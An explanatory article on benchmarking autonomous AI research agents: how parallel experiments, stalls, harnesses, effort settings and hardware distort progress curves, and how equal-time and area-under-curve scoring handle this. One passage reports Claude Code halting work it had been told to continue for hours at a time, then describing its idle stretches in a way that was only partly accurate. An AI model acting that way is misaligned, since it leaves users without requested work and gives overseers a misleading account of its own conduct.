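# Comparing autonomous research agents fairly when their runs differ in parallelism, waiting time, harness and effort

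## What a research agent's run consists of, and how it is timed

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries out experiments on its own for hours or days. It decides what to try, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. The agent consists of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and software that lets the model open files, run commands and keep notes. Most such agents so far do research on machine learning itself, because a computer can score that work automatically, for example by measuring how soon a training method reaches a target. In 2026 several groups published charts comparing agents' progress over days of running. To interpret such a chart, readers need to know what went into each run and what the time axis measures.

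### The research loop

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe each step in the work cycle of an agent that spent about ten weeks redesigning an image-recognition network. The agent starts each cycle by reading its own research log and, if useful, searching the literature. It proposes one change and writes down why. It then edits the code, checks that the new version stays within the limits on size and computation, records the plan in the log, and submits one experiment to a shared computing cluster. Its turn ends there, and a signal wakes it when the job finishes. The agent then reads the score from the training log, compares it with the best version so far, and reverts the change unless the score is better.

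That agent submitted about 150 jobs and used roughly 2,400 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour). The typical job took two and a half hours, and the longest took about six days. Safdar and Saadeldin allowed only one experiment at a time so that each result would reflect a single change, and they accepted that the run would take longer.

Other groups' loops have the same basic structure and differ mainly in what the agent may do while it waits. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the command that starts a job returns at once, so the agent can go on reading, planning and launching other jobs. Each result arrives in the agent's session as soon as it is ready.

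### A running example: the NanoGPT optimizer speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible to a set validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text held back from its training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. These records are on the original track, where entrants may change almost anything except the data and are scored on training time.

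In a newer track, the organisers fix the model architecture and the data. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its internal weights) and closely related settings, such as the starting weights and the schedule that sets the size of the adjustments during training. Entries are scored instead by the number of training steps, where each step is one adjustment. There is no limit on how long a step takes, so a slow optimizer can win if it needs fewer steps.

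Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, turned this track into a test of research agents. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models. The task is to train a model with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights) to a validation loss of 3.28 in the fewest steps. The agents start from a script that needs 3,290 steps. The best human claim was 2,600 steps, which was still awaiting acceptance on the public leaderboard. The agents know that a better script exists, but they have no internet access and must find it themselves.

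A claim needs more than one good training, because the same recipe ends at a slightly different loss depending on the random seed that sets its starting weights, and one lucky seed could bring the loss below 3.28. The agent therefore has to train its recipe eight times, on seeds it cannot change, and a checking script accepts the claim only if the mean of the eight losses is below 3.27859. With that margin, a recipe has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck alone. Bakouch (2026), the benchmark's author, says in the talk *the era of (auto) research* that one training on this track takes 15 to 20 minutes. Eight in a row would therefore occupy a machine for two hours or more.

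Prime Intellect reports results as the share of the gap between baseline and human claim that an agent has closed. If *s* is the lowest number of steps in an accepted claim, then

share of the gap closed = (3,290 − *s*) / (3,290 − 2,600) = (3,290 − *s*) / 690.

The top entry on Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* leaderboard, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, 564 fewer than the baseline. The human claim is 690 steps below the baseline, so the model scores 564/690, or 81.7%. An agent that beat the human claim would score more than 100%. Every seven steps saved add about one percentage point, however hard they were to find.

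### Model, harness, effort setting and hardware

A run is one continuous attempt by an agent at a task, from launch to stop. The experimenter chooses four things for each run, but charts usually label it with only one of them, the model.

Another is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) calls the search procedure the "scaffold" and the program that executes it the "harness", while Prime Intellect uses "harness" for the whole, which is simpler and adequate for most purposes. A model's native harness is the one made by its own developer. Experimenters can instead run every model in one common harness, and many comparisons mix the two approaches. For example, *VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) ran two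 OpenAI models in Codex and four models from Chinese developers in Claude Code, a competitor's product.

The effort setting, which has levels such as high, xhigh and max, controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Peng and colleagues set their OpenAI models to xhigh. On Prime Intellect's leaderboard, Fable 5 ran at high and the related model Opus 5 ran at max.

Hardware determines how long an experiment takes and how many can run at once. Prime Intellect gave each run one server, or node, with eight Nvidia H200 processors. METR (2026) gave each of six agents continuous use of four nodes with older H100 processors to work on the original speedrun. An agent with four nodes can test four ideas in the time that an agent with one node tests one, and readers would not be able to tell this difference from the model's name or the hours elapsed.

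### The progress curve

A run is usually shown as a progress curve, which plots the best validated result so far against time or some other budget. The curve stays level while experiments fail and jumps when one succeeds. The level stretches can be long. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a system called "autoresearch" to let an agent work for two days on training a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or one for every 35 experiments. Runs also differ in the size and frequency of their gains. Among the runs that Bakouch showed, Claude's record improved in small, frequent steps, while that of Kimi, a Chinese model, jumped suddenly on the fourth day.

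The definition includes the word "validated" because the best of many noisy measurements is usually somewhat lucky. Agents in the Athanor campaign remeasured 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The excess was small, averaging 0.4 points in a campaign that gained about 50. METR found a worse case with two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Their raw curves showed progress on the speedrun, but the final recipes were no better than the starting point when METR re-tested them, so the apparent progress was noise.

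Prime Intellect's eight-training rule guards against this, but it also shifts the curve slightly later. A jump appears when the agent finishes validating an idea, which may be hours after the experiment that first suggested it.

### Three meanings of "parallel"

An agent works in parallel when it has several experiments running at once. In an earlier trial, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents could launch jobs on any idle machines in the company's cluster. Over two weeks they ran about 10,000 trainings and used about 14,000 H200-hours, which averages about 42 GPUs in use at a time, or about five nodes.

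Parallelism can also mean several agents thinking at once. A main agent can start subagents, which are further copies of a model with their own instructions, to read papers, propose ideas or audit results. This adds reasoning but doesn't necessarily add experiments. One agent in the 153-run study told its subagents only to analyse and not to launch anything. In the May trial, Codex could run six subagents at a time by default, until Prime Intellect raised the limit to 50. Agents can also work as equals. Athanor's four agents each had their own eight-processor node, so they could run experiments in parallel as well as think in parallel, and they read one another's notes and built on one another's trained models. *Glite ARF* (2026), a framework for parallel coding agents, ran as many as twelve tasks at once in one campaign.

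Independent runs share nothing while in progress. Prime Intellect launched at least three runs for most of its entries, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising. A result picked this way is a best-of-*k*, the best of *k* separate attempts by the same agent. Its curve shows the hours of the winning run but omits those spent on the others.

A run's width is the number of experiments or agents running at the same moment. Lupidi and colleagues use "parallel" in a different sense. Their "parallel scaffolds" keep a population of candidate solutions, often arranged as a tree, while sequential ones refine a single line of work. The term describes how the search is organized, not how many programs are running at a given moment.

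### What the clock counts

Wall-clock time is all the time that passes between the start of a run and a given moment. It consists of the agent's own work, experiments running, jobs queueing for hardware, delays at the model's provider, and stalls. The "time horizon" often quoted for AI models is a different quantity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it measures how long a task takes human experts, not how long the agent runs.

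How a run's time divides between the agent's own work and its experiments depends heavily on the task. Athanor's agents trained a language model of four billion parameters, which is slow. An agent's turn lasted 4 seconds at the median, a reinforcement-learning job 1.6 hours and a full evaluation 26 minutes. Reasoning took 3.6% of about 416 agent-hours, and waiting for jobs took 87%. *IdleSpec* (2026) reports a similar imbalance on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where running tools took more than 12.5 times as long as reasoning. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), by contrast, each simulation lasted well under a minute, and the research agent's reading, planning and editing took 25.6 of 62.2 hours, or 41%. Doubling the speed of that work would have saved about a fifth of the time, whereas doubling the speed of reasoning in Athanor would have saved less than 2%.

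Agents have to queue wherever they share machines. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had to wait its turn on a university cluster, and in Prime Intellect's May trial the cluster cancelled an agent's job whenever a person wanted the node. Reserving a node removes competition from other users, but an agent's own jobs can still queue behind one another.

Provider delays occur because the model usually runs on its developer's servers, not on the machine that runs the experiments. If those servers respond slowly, limit requests or fail, the agent can do nothing until they recover, though jobs it has already launched keep running.

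A stall is a period when neither the agent nor any of its experiments is running. In the May trial, Claude Code stopped after 47 hours, saying it had run out of ideas, although it had been explicitly told to continue. Nothing happened for 2 hours and 31 minutes, until a person told it to go on. Stalls like this took up about 22 hours of the session, while Codex had almost none on the same task. The computing platform can also cause stalls. During the Athanor campaign, it took back three of the four nodes for 11 to 69 minutes each, and the operators added the lost minutes to the affected agent's allowance. They were therefore counting a form of working time, which is wall-clock time minus the kinds of waiting that a stated rule excludes.

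When an agent does one thing at a time, the times for these parts add up to the wall-clock total. The parts overlap when the agent works in parallel. For example, it may be reasoning while four training jobs run and a fifth waits in the queue, so one hour of wall-clock time includes four hours of experiments.

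## How the same research gives different curves against time

When experiments overlap, two runs can do the same research and still produce very different progress curves. A small model gives the size of the difference. Suppose a run consists of *N* experiments of length *e*. Before each one, the agent spends a decision time *d* reading the last result and preparing the next experiment. If it does one experiment at a time, then

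serial time = *N*(*d* + *e*).

An agent that works in batches launches *p* experiments together, waits for all of them, and then spends a decision time *D* planning the next batch. It needs *N*/*p* batches, so

parallel time = (*N*/*p*)(*D* + *e*).

Suppose two agents each run 48 experiments, and each experiment occupies one GPU for 10 minutes. A serial agent that needs 2 minutes for each decision takes 48 × 12 = 576 minutes, or 9.6 hours. A parallel agent that runs eight experiments at once and needs 6 minutes to plan each batch takes 6 × 16 = 96 minutes, or 1.6 hours. If the experiments and their results are the same, both agents end with the same recipe, but the parallel agent's curve reaches it in one sixth of the time.

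If the parallel agent stops for three hours halfway through, much as Claude Code did in Prime Intellect's May trial, its run takes 4.6 hours and its sixfold lead shrinks to about twofold, although its research is the same.

Real runs roughly fit the model. SkyPilot, whose software launches jobs on computing clusters, gave Claude Code 16 GPUs for Karpathy's autoresearch task. With one GPU, each cycle takes about six minutes, one for editing, reading and planning and five for training, so an agent completes about ten experiments an hour. With 16 GPUs, it completed about 90 an hour, in waves of 10 to 13. At twelve experiments per wave, a new wave started every eight minutes, which leaves three minutes besides training for planning, launching and set-up. Throughput rose ninefold instead of sixteenfold, partly because the waves did not fill all the GPUs and partly because a wave takes longer to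 plan than a single experiment.

The parallel formula holds only when all the experiments in a batch finish together. If one experiment in each batch of eight took 20 minutes, the other seven GPUs would sit idle until it finished, and the parallel run would take 2.6 hours instead of 1.6. An agent can avoid this by working asynchronously, starting a new experiment whenever one finishes. *Asynchronous Batch Bayesian Optimisation with Improved Local Penalisation* (2019) compared asynchronous search with waiting for each batch, on test problems with randomly varying run times. Asynchronous search ran more experiments in the same time, so it improved faster by the clock.

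*Performance Analysis of Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration in Parallel Computing Environments* (Sürer and Wild, 2024) presents a fuller version of this model for programs that choose settings for slow simulations. In this version, every run time and decision time can vary. The number of experiments a method needs to reach a given accuracy is a separate input, because it can change with batch size.

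### Added hardware and fixed hardware

The 1.6-hour run used eight GPUs and the 9.6-hour run used one, so the sixfold lead reflects both a different way of working and eight times as much hardware.

Suppose instead that both agents have the same eight GPUs, so the serial agent can spread each experiment over all eight. If the work divides perfectly, a 10-minute experiment takes 1.25 minutes, and the serial run takes 48 × (2 + 1.25) = 156 minutes, or 2.6 hours. The gap between the two agents falls from eight hours to one.

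What remains of the gap is decision time. The experiments now take an hour in total in either run, while decisions take 96 minutes in the serial run and 36 in the parallel one. On fixed hardware with perfect spreading, the general formula is

serial time − parallel time = *N*(*d* − *D*/*p*).

The parallel agent is ahead only if planning a batch of eight takes less than eight times as long as planning one experiment. If planning a batch took 16 minutes, the two runs would finish together.

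Splitting a job across more GPUs rarely speeds it up in proportion, because the GPUs have to exchange data and every job has a start-up time that extra GPUs do not shorten. If eight GPUs made each experiment only four times faster, the serial run would take 3.6 hours. Experimenters with a fixed set of machines have to choose between faster experiments and more of them at once. As Sürer and Wild note, giving each experiment more processors proportionally reduces the maximum number that can run at once.

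Some comparisons fix hardware at a level that rules out parallel experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that plans research together. To match the computing available to rival systems on one benchmark, its developers limited it to a single H100 GPU per task. The agents could still reason in parallel, but their GPU experiments ran one after another. That comparison tests how well the team chooses experiments and leaves out most of what it might gain from running them in parallel.

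### GPU-hours used and GPU-hours reserved

An experimenter could count GPU-hours instead of elapsed time. This could mean GPU-hours used, the time experiments occupy GPUs, or GPU-hours reserved, the time GPUs are set aside for the agent, whether or not anything runs on them. The 48 experiments use 8 GPU-hours in every arrangement, but the GPU-hours reserved vary eightfold.

| Arrangement | Wall-clock time | GPU-hours used | GPU-hours reserved |
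|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, one GPU | 9.6 h | 8 | 9.6 |
| Parallel, eight GPUs | 1.6 h | 8 | 12.8 |
| Parallel, eight GPUs, three-hour stall | 4.6 h | 8 | 36.8 |
| Serial, each experiment spread over eight GPUs | 2.6 h | 8 | 20.8 |
| Serial, one GPU busy out of eight reserved | 9.6 h | 8 | 76.8 |

*ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova et al., 2026) reports this kind of difference between runs of a single model. Its benchmark gives agents simulated GPUs that replay recorded experiments at their original speed, so every agent that launches the same job gets the same result after the same delay. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out the same 16 training jobs in three separate runs. The fastest run reserved four GPUs for 1.74 hours (6.9 GPU-hours), and the slowest reserved them for 3.68 hours (14.7 GPU-hours). In the slowest run, the agent set up data preparation with one processor task per recipe, and all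 four GPUs sat idle for two hours between waves of training.

Even the GPU-hours used can overstate the useful work. In another task, the agent had to decide which of nine optimizers to adopt. Eight visibly failed the adoption rule within their first half hour of training, but Opus trained all nine to the end, in 50 runs. This took 19 hours and kept the GPUs busy 93% of the time, whereas a schedule that stopped the failures early took 4 hours. Across nine tasks, Pakhomov and colleagues found that 52% of reserved GPU time went to work the answer needed, 22% went to work it did not need, and 26% was idle. They chose tasks on which agents waste time, so these shares do not describe research in general. In Athanor's campaign, by contrast, jobs held 3,086 GPU-hours, about 93% of those available.

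A stall adds nothing to the GPU-hours a run uses, but it can add to the GPU-hours reserved for it. When asked about its long idle stretches in the May trial, Claude wrote that they "are not burning GPUs". That is true of GPU-hours used, but it is true of GPU-hours reserved only if other users get the machines back during the stall. In its 153-run study, Prime Intellect kept a node for the agent throughout, so stalls did add to the GPU-hours reserved.

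### Amdahl's law and decisions that cannot be split

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that more processors cannot speed up limits the gain from adding them. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

In the serial run on one GPU, experiments take 10 of every 12 minutes, so *f* = 5/6. Spreading each experiment over eight GPUs gives *s* = 8 and an overall speed-up of 3.7, which shortens the run from 9.6 to 2.6 hours. Even with unlimited GPUs, the speed-up could not exceed 6, because the 48 decisions alone take 1.6 hours.

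The maximum speed-up from faster jobs is much lower when decisions take a larger share of the time. Athanor's agents waited for jobs 87% of the time, so jobs eight times faster would have made their sessions about 4.2 times faster, and instantaneous jobs would have made them at most 7.7 times faster. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, the research agent's own work took 41% of the time, so even instantaneous evaluations would have made the research only 2.4 times faster. Faster simulation would have helped even less, because simulation took at most about 8% of the total time. Between 86% and 97% of the evaluation time was spent on calls to a second language model that wrote strategies for the simulated players.

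An agent can split some work among subagents, for example by asking each to read a different log, but a decision that depends on a result has to wait for that result. Long experiments also limit how much time parallelism can save. One *ComputeWise* task has 40 evaluations that need 36.1 GPU-hours in total, including one that takes 8.1 hours on a single GPU. The best schedule on four GPUs takes just over nine hours. Using eight GPUs could save only about an hour, because the longest evaluation would still take 8.1 hours.

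Amdahl's formula applies to a fixed amount of work. Agents with more machines often do more work instead of finishing sooner, a possibility that the computer scientist John Gustafson emphasised in 1988. In the 9.6 hours the serial agent takes, the parallel agent in the example could complete 36 batches, or 288 experiments.

### The loss of feedback within a batch

Batching reduces total decision time by replacing 48 decisions with six. But the agent has to choose all eight experiments in a batch before it sees any of their results, so it chooses them with less information.

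When the parallel agent chooses its last batch, it has 40 results to consult, not many fewer than the 47 the serial agent has when it chooses its last experiment. But the parallel agent has had only five chances to change direction, compared with 47 for the serial agent. If the best recipe depends on ten discoveries, each suggested by the one before, an agent that works in six batches cannot reach it, however many experiments it puts in each batch.

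Researchers have studied this loss in Bayesian optimisation, where a program fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization Using Satisficing Thompson Sampling for Time-Sensitive Black-Box Optimization* (2023) points out that when *M* experiments are always running, the program picks each new one without the results of the *M* − 1 still in progress. However, running experiments in parallel fits more of them into the same time.

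For some methods the missing results hardly matter. In *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*, Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) analysed a method that randomly draws one plausible version of the statistical model and picks the best experiment according to that version. They proved that dividing *n* experiments among several workers is essentially equivalent to running *n* in sequence. *Parallelizing Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2012) reached a similar conclusion for another method, provided that batches grow only slowly as the search gets longer.

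*Think Global and Act Local* (2021) gave a search program the same total number of experiments in batches of one, two, four and eight. Larger batches cut wall-clock time almost in proportion to their size, but the final results were slightly worse, and the gap seemed to grow with batch size.

*Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2011) cites earlier results showing that choosing experiments in batches generally did worse than choosing them one at a time, especially when the total number of experiments was small. Its method batches experiments only when the result of one would hardly affect the choice of another. In *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025), a theoretical study of repeated choices between uncertain options, batching unavoidably worsens results only when the number of batches falls below a threshold. That threshold rises extremely slowly with the length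 of the search.

More experiments also bring diminishing returns. *Parallel Gaussian Process Optimization with Upper Confidence Bound and Pure Exploration* (Contal, Buffoni and colleagues, 2013) gives a guarantee on regret, the total shortfall compared with always making the best choice. For the same number of rounds, running experiments in batches of *K* improves this guarantee by a factor of about √*K*, or 2.8 for a batch of eight. Serial search has similar diminishing returns, so the gap between 2.8 and 8 does not by itself measure the feedback lost by running experiments in parallel.

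These findings apply only partly to research agents. They concern programs that search a predefined space of settings, whereas a research agent writes new code in response to what it finds, so its later experiments may depend more on earlier results. The theorems also mostly concern long searches, and a search of six batches is very short.

In the model, a parallel agent with eight GPUs stays ahead of a serial agent with one unless it needs more than 288 experiments to learn what the serial agent learns from 48. When both agents use the same eight GPUs, the parallel agent loses its lead once it needs more than 78.

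### What each confound does to a progress curve

Running experiments in parallel compresses the curve. A record set by the 24th experiment appears after 4.8 hours on the serial agent's curve and after 48 minutes on the parallel agent's. The first result is an exception, since it takes the serial agent 12 minutes and the parallel agent 16. The parallel agent's curve is also coarser, because results arrive eight at a time and several small gains can merge into a single jump.

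A stall adds a flat stretch to the curve and shifts everything after it to the right. This looks the same as a run of failed experiments. The parallel agent could have completed eleven batches in three hours, so a reader who sees a three-hour plateau cannot tell whether the agent tried 88 ideas without success or tried nothing. Telling these cases apart requires a log of when the agent and its jobs were active.

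A different harness changes the slope because it changes both which experiments the agent runs and how quickly it runs them. Pakhomov and colleagues built a harness that makes the agent decide in advance which early results would make other jobs unnecessary. In one task, the agent had to find which methods of compressing a language model's working memory kept its scores within two points of the uncompressed model's. Without the harness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran all 40 available evaluations and took 9.7 hours. With it, the same model rejected six candidates within about half an hour, dropped 21 of its 36 planned evaluations, and finished in 4.5 hours. Both runs had four GPUs and produced correct answers.

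Raising the effort setting makes each decision take longer but can improve decisions enough to reduce the number of experiments needed, so it is more likely to shorten a run when experiments are slow. Suppose that higher effort doubles the serial agent's decision time from 2 to 4 minutes but reduces the number of experiments it needs from 48 to 36. On one GPU, the run then takes 8.4 hours instead of 9.6. When each experiment is spread over eight GPUs, the same change lengthens the run from 2.6 hours to 3.15.

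Which method comes first can also depend on the target. Sürer and Wild compared a slow method that chose experiments well with a quicker one that needed more of them. The quicker method was first to reduce the error to 0.01, but the slower one was first to reach 0.0001. A chart that stopped at 0.01 would have put the wrong method first for anyone who needed 0.0001.

### What rescaling the time axis can correct

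Stretching or cutting a chart's time axis gives only a rough correction. Under the model, the correction for width is to multiply the parallel agent's times by *p*(*d* + *e*)/(*D* + *e*), which is 6 in the example. SkyPilot's claim of a ninefold speed-up similarly compares an actual run of 8 hours with a simulated serial run of about 72. A log of a parallel run does not contain *d*, the time the agent would have needed for single decisions, and the width often varies during a run. Most importantly, the stretched curve keeps the parallel agent's choice of experiments, whereas a serial agent would have seen the first result before choosing the second experiment and might have chosen a different one.

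Cutting out a stall is simpler because it removes no work, but a stall can affect what happens afterwards. In the May trial, Claude found Contra-Muon, an optimizer published by a human contributor, only after it stopped and the experimenters restarted it. The restarted agent fetched the latest public submissions, which neither agent reliably did during a run. Prime Intellect called this an unfair advantage for Claude. Removing the idle hours from the chart would leave that advantage in place and make the discovery look faster.

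Stretching the time axis cannot correct for a different harness or effort setting, because it changes only when each result appears, while the harness and effort setting change which experiments the agent does and what it concludes from them. There is no constant correction factor either. Sonnet's harness roughly halved its time on the compression task but brought no improvement on a task in which every evaluation was necessary. In Sürer and Wild's example, the slower method starts behind and finishes ahead, so no single factor could turn one curve into the other. To find out how a model would have done with another harness or effort setting, an experimenter has to run it again.

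## The case for giving every agent the same wall-clock time

Rescaling a chart's time axis is only a rough correction, so experimenters have to decide before the runs which resource to give every agent equally. The simplest choice is wall-clock time. Every agent gets the same task, the same hardware and the same number of hours, and the experimenter compares their best validated results when time runs out.

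Giving every agent the same wall-clock time matches how people use research agents. A team that needs a better training recipe by Friday wants the agent that will produce the best one by then. The team doesn't care whether the agent runs its experiments one at a time or eight at once, or how much of the week it spends waiting.

Equal time is also easy to enforce and check. The experimenter can shut down the machine at the deadline, and an outsider needs only the start and stop times to confirm that two runs had the same budget. Checking working time instead would require a log of every pause and a rule for which pauses count. An hour is the same unit for every kind of agent, whereas an "experiment" or a "step" may be a different amount of work in a tree search than in a single loop.

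Supporters of equal time can also argue that planning one's time is a research skill. A scientist who has a machine for a week must decide how long to spend on small trials, when to start the long final training run, and what else to run in the meantime. If two agents each have eight GPUs and only one uses them all, that agent has earned its lead, and correcting for parallelism would remove credit for a good decision.

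The argument holds only if the agents run on the same hardware. They also need to know their time limit so they can plan for it.

### Benchmarks with a fixed number of hours

Several benchmarks from late 2026 give every agent the same wall-clock time. *AUTOEMBED* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026) gives each agent ten hours on one H100 GPU to train a text-embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. *AutoRAGBench* (Gu, 2026) allows six hours on one H800 GPU to build a system that looks up documents before it answers a question. The best agent on *AutoRAGBench* averaged 56.1 points, against 44.4 for the best human-designed systems, but the six-hour limit applied only to the agents.

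*RSI-Master* (2026) compares single agents with a swarm of agents that explores several directions at once. Both setups get 12 hours and use the same model, Kimi K3. The swarm can do more thinking in that time, but it has no extra GPUs, so coordination has to produce enough benefit before the deadline to justify the time it takes.

Giving agents equal time can require changing the agents. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared four agents, all using Qwen3.8 Flash, on 15 medical prediction tasks, such as estimating how long patients will survive. Each agent attempted each task three times, and each run had 12 hours on its own virtual machine with eight processor threads and 16 GB of memory.

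Two of these agents, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, are normally limited by iterations rather than hours. AIDE searches a tree of candidate programs. AI Scientist v2 has a separate iteration quota for each of four stages, from a first implementation to tests of which parts of the method matter. Zhou, Zou and colleagues raised AIDE's iteration limit so that it could run for the full 12 hours, and they divided AI Scientist v2's time among its stages in proportion to the original quotas.

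On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.517. Codex instructed to test one change at a time averaged 0.518, AIDE 0.474 and AI Scientist v2 0.355. AI Scientist v2 trailed mostly because 12 of its 45 submissions were invalid and counted as zero. Without them it averaged 0.467, close to AIDE. Every agent had the same number of hours, but the experimenters chose how AI Scientist v2 divided them, and another division might have suited it better.

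### AutoResearchExam and the area under the curve

Scoring agents only at the deadline gives the same score to an agent that found its best result in the second hour and one that found the same result in the last hour. *AutoResearchExam*, published by the AI company Bespoke Labs in September 2026, scores the whole progress curve instead.

The benchmark has 29 machine-learning research tasks, such as making a language model generate text faster on ordinary processors. Each agent has 24 hours per task and can submit any number of solutions. After each submission, it sees a validation score and the time remaining. The score that counts comes from a separate hidden test, and the agent never sees it. Bespoke Labs ran all models in the same harness, Terminus 2, at the highest effort setting available at the time.

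Tasks have different units, so Bespoke Labs converts each score to a reward between 0 and 1. Typically a trivial solution earns 0 and a strong reference solution earns 0.5. If *u* is the agent's improvement over the trivial solution, measured in units of the reference solution's improvement, then

reward = *u* / (1 + *u*).

An agent that improves twice as much as the reference therefore earns 0.67, and one that improves three times as much earns 0.75. For some types of task, Bespoke Labs calculates *u* from logarithms of the scores.

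The final measure is the area under the autoresearch curve, or AUARC. If the agent holds hidden-test reward *r*₁ for a time Δ*t*₁, then *r*₂ for Δ*t*₂, and so on through a run of total length *T*, then

AUARC = (*r*₁Δ*t*₁ + *r*₂Δ*t*₂ + … + *r*ₙΔ*t*ₙ) / *T*.

This is the time-weighted average reward over the run. At any moment, the reward is the hidden-test result of the submission with the best validation score so far. The reward can therefore fall when a new submission scores higher on validation but lower on the hidden test.

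Suppose agent A reaches a reward of 0.4 at hour 2 and never improves. Over 24 hours it scores 0.4 × 22 / 24 = 0.367. Agent B reaches 0.3 at hour 6 and 0.6 at hour 16, so it scores (0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 8) / 24 = 0.325. A scores higher, although B finishes with a much better solution. Where *u* is a simple ratio, B's final improvement is 1.5 times the reference's, while A's is two thirds of the reference's.

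The result also depends on when the run ends. If neither agent improves after hour 16, their scores at three possible deadlines would be those below.

| Deadline | A's final reward | B's final reward | A's AUARC | B's AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.333 | 0.150 |
| 24 hours | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.367 | 0.325 |
| 36 hours | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.378 | 0.417 |

B's reward passes A's at hour 16, but its area does not catch up with A's until hour 29, because the area includes the earlier hours when A was ahead.

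The real results were similar. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra often started with a strong solution, and its average reward was the highest for about the first three hours. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then overtook it, but did not take a narrow lead on area until about hour 22. Astra would probably have ranked first in a 12-hour test with the same measure.

Long runs can also separate models that look similar early on. On 22 tasks that need no GPU, Claude Opus 5 had an average reward of 0.441 after its first 200 turns, and Muse Spark 1.3 had 0.403. By the end of the full runs, Opus 5 had 0.592 and Muse Spark had 0.449. Even so, about 79% of Muse Spark's runs on the whole benchmark still made gains after hour 12, the highest share of any model. Bespoke Labs concludes that a single time budget can miss differences between models. Experimenters who favour equal time can address this by reporting results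 at several deadlines.

A stall can also change the ranking. Suppose B was stalled for its first four hours. Without the stall, B would have reached 0.3 at hour 2 and 0.6 at hour 12, and would have scored 0.425 to A's 0.367, assuming it gained nothing more in the four extra hours at the end. Dividing B's original area by the 20 hours in which it could work gives 0.39, which is still higher than A's score.

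The cost of a stall depends on when it happens. If a stall of *L* hours begins when the agent holds reward *r*, and it delays every later result by *L* hours, then

loss in AUARC = *L*(*R* − *r*) / *T*,

where *R* is the final reward, provided that the agent still reaches *R* before the deadline and would not have gone beyond it. At the start of B's run, the four-hour stall costs 4 × 0.6 / 24 = 0.1. Between B's two improvements it would cost 0.05, and after the second it would cost nothing.

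### How well agents use their time

Including time planning in the test can affect the results because the evidence so far shows that agents differ widely in how well they plan their time, and that some fail seriously at it.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) contains five tasks built from machine-learning papers that had won special recognition at conferences. Each task includes the paper's data, evaluation code and baseline methods, but not its new method. The agents' goal was to beat the baselines. The main agent, based on GPT-5, had one A100 GPU, 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs.

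Poor use of time was a recurring failure. Agents launched compute-intensive training before checking that their code worked, reserved no time for the final grading, and left GPUs underused. In one run, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 started a training job whose log file stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The job had crashed, but the agent checked the file at least six times over roughly the next eight hours, noticed that it was frozen, and decided that the output was probably just delayed. A careful researcher would have investigated much sooner, so it seems fair to count those hours against the agent.

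Running jobs in parallel also went badly. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for running several training jobs in the background, expecting it to test more ideas in the same time. With the tool, the agent scored above zero on the main measure in only one of the five tasks. In another, it launched three jobs, saw that their logs were empty, assumed they had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. The size of the decline is uncertain because results on these tasks varied widely between runs even without the tool, but the agent's logs show how it wasted the time.

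More hours did not solve the problem. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and when the experimenters gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, most of the extra time went on retries. On a task about matching images with text, runs probably ran out of money before time, since they spent an average of $9.66 of their $10 on the main part alone. An experimenter who sets limits on both time and money should report which one ended each run.

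The *ResearchGym* agents used models from 2025, and some newer models plan much better. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents between four and 12 hours for each of six AI development tasks, with the same hardware for every agent on a given task. In one task, agents had 12 hours and four Nvidia GB300 GPUs to design and train a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 started its main training run after 44 minutes. It also tied the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, to elapsed time so that the rate would fall to zero just before the deadline.

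On that task, the agents did very different amounts of computing with the same reserved GPU-hours. The five best runs each used between 1.1 × 10²⁰ and 1.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for training, while no other valid run used more than 6.7 × 10¹⁹. The difference arose mainly because the five best agents managed to get compiled GPU code working, which ran faster. In an equal-time comparison, an agent therefore gets credit for getting more out of each GPU as well as for keeping it busy.

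More compute does not guarantee a better result, though. A human-designed recipe used about twice as much compute as Opus 5.5 in the same 12 hours and produced a worse model. An idle GPU is not always a sign of bad planning, either. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol barely used its one GPU when the task was to write a coding harness, but much of that work is ordinary programming that doesn't need a GPU.

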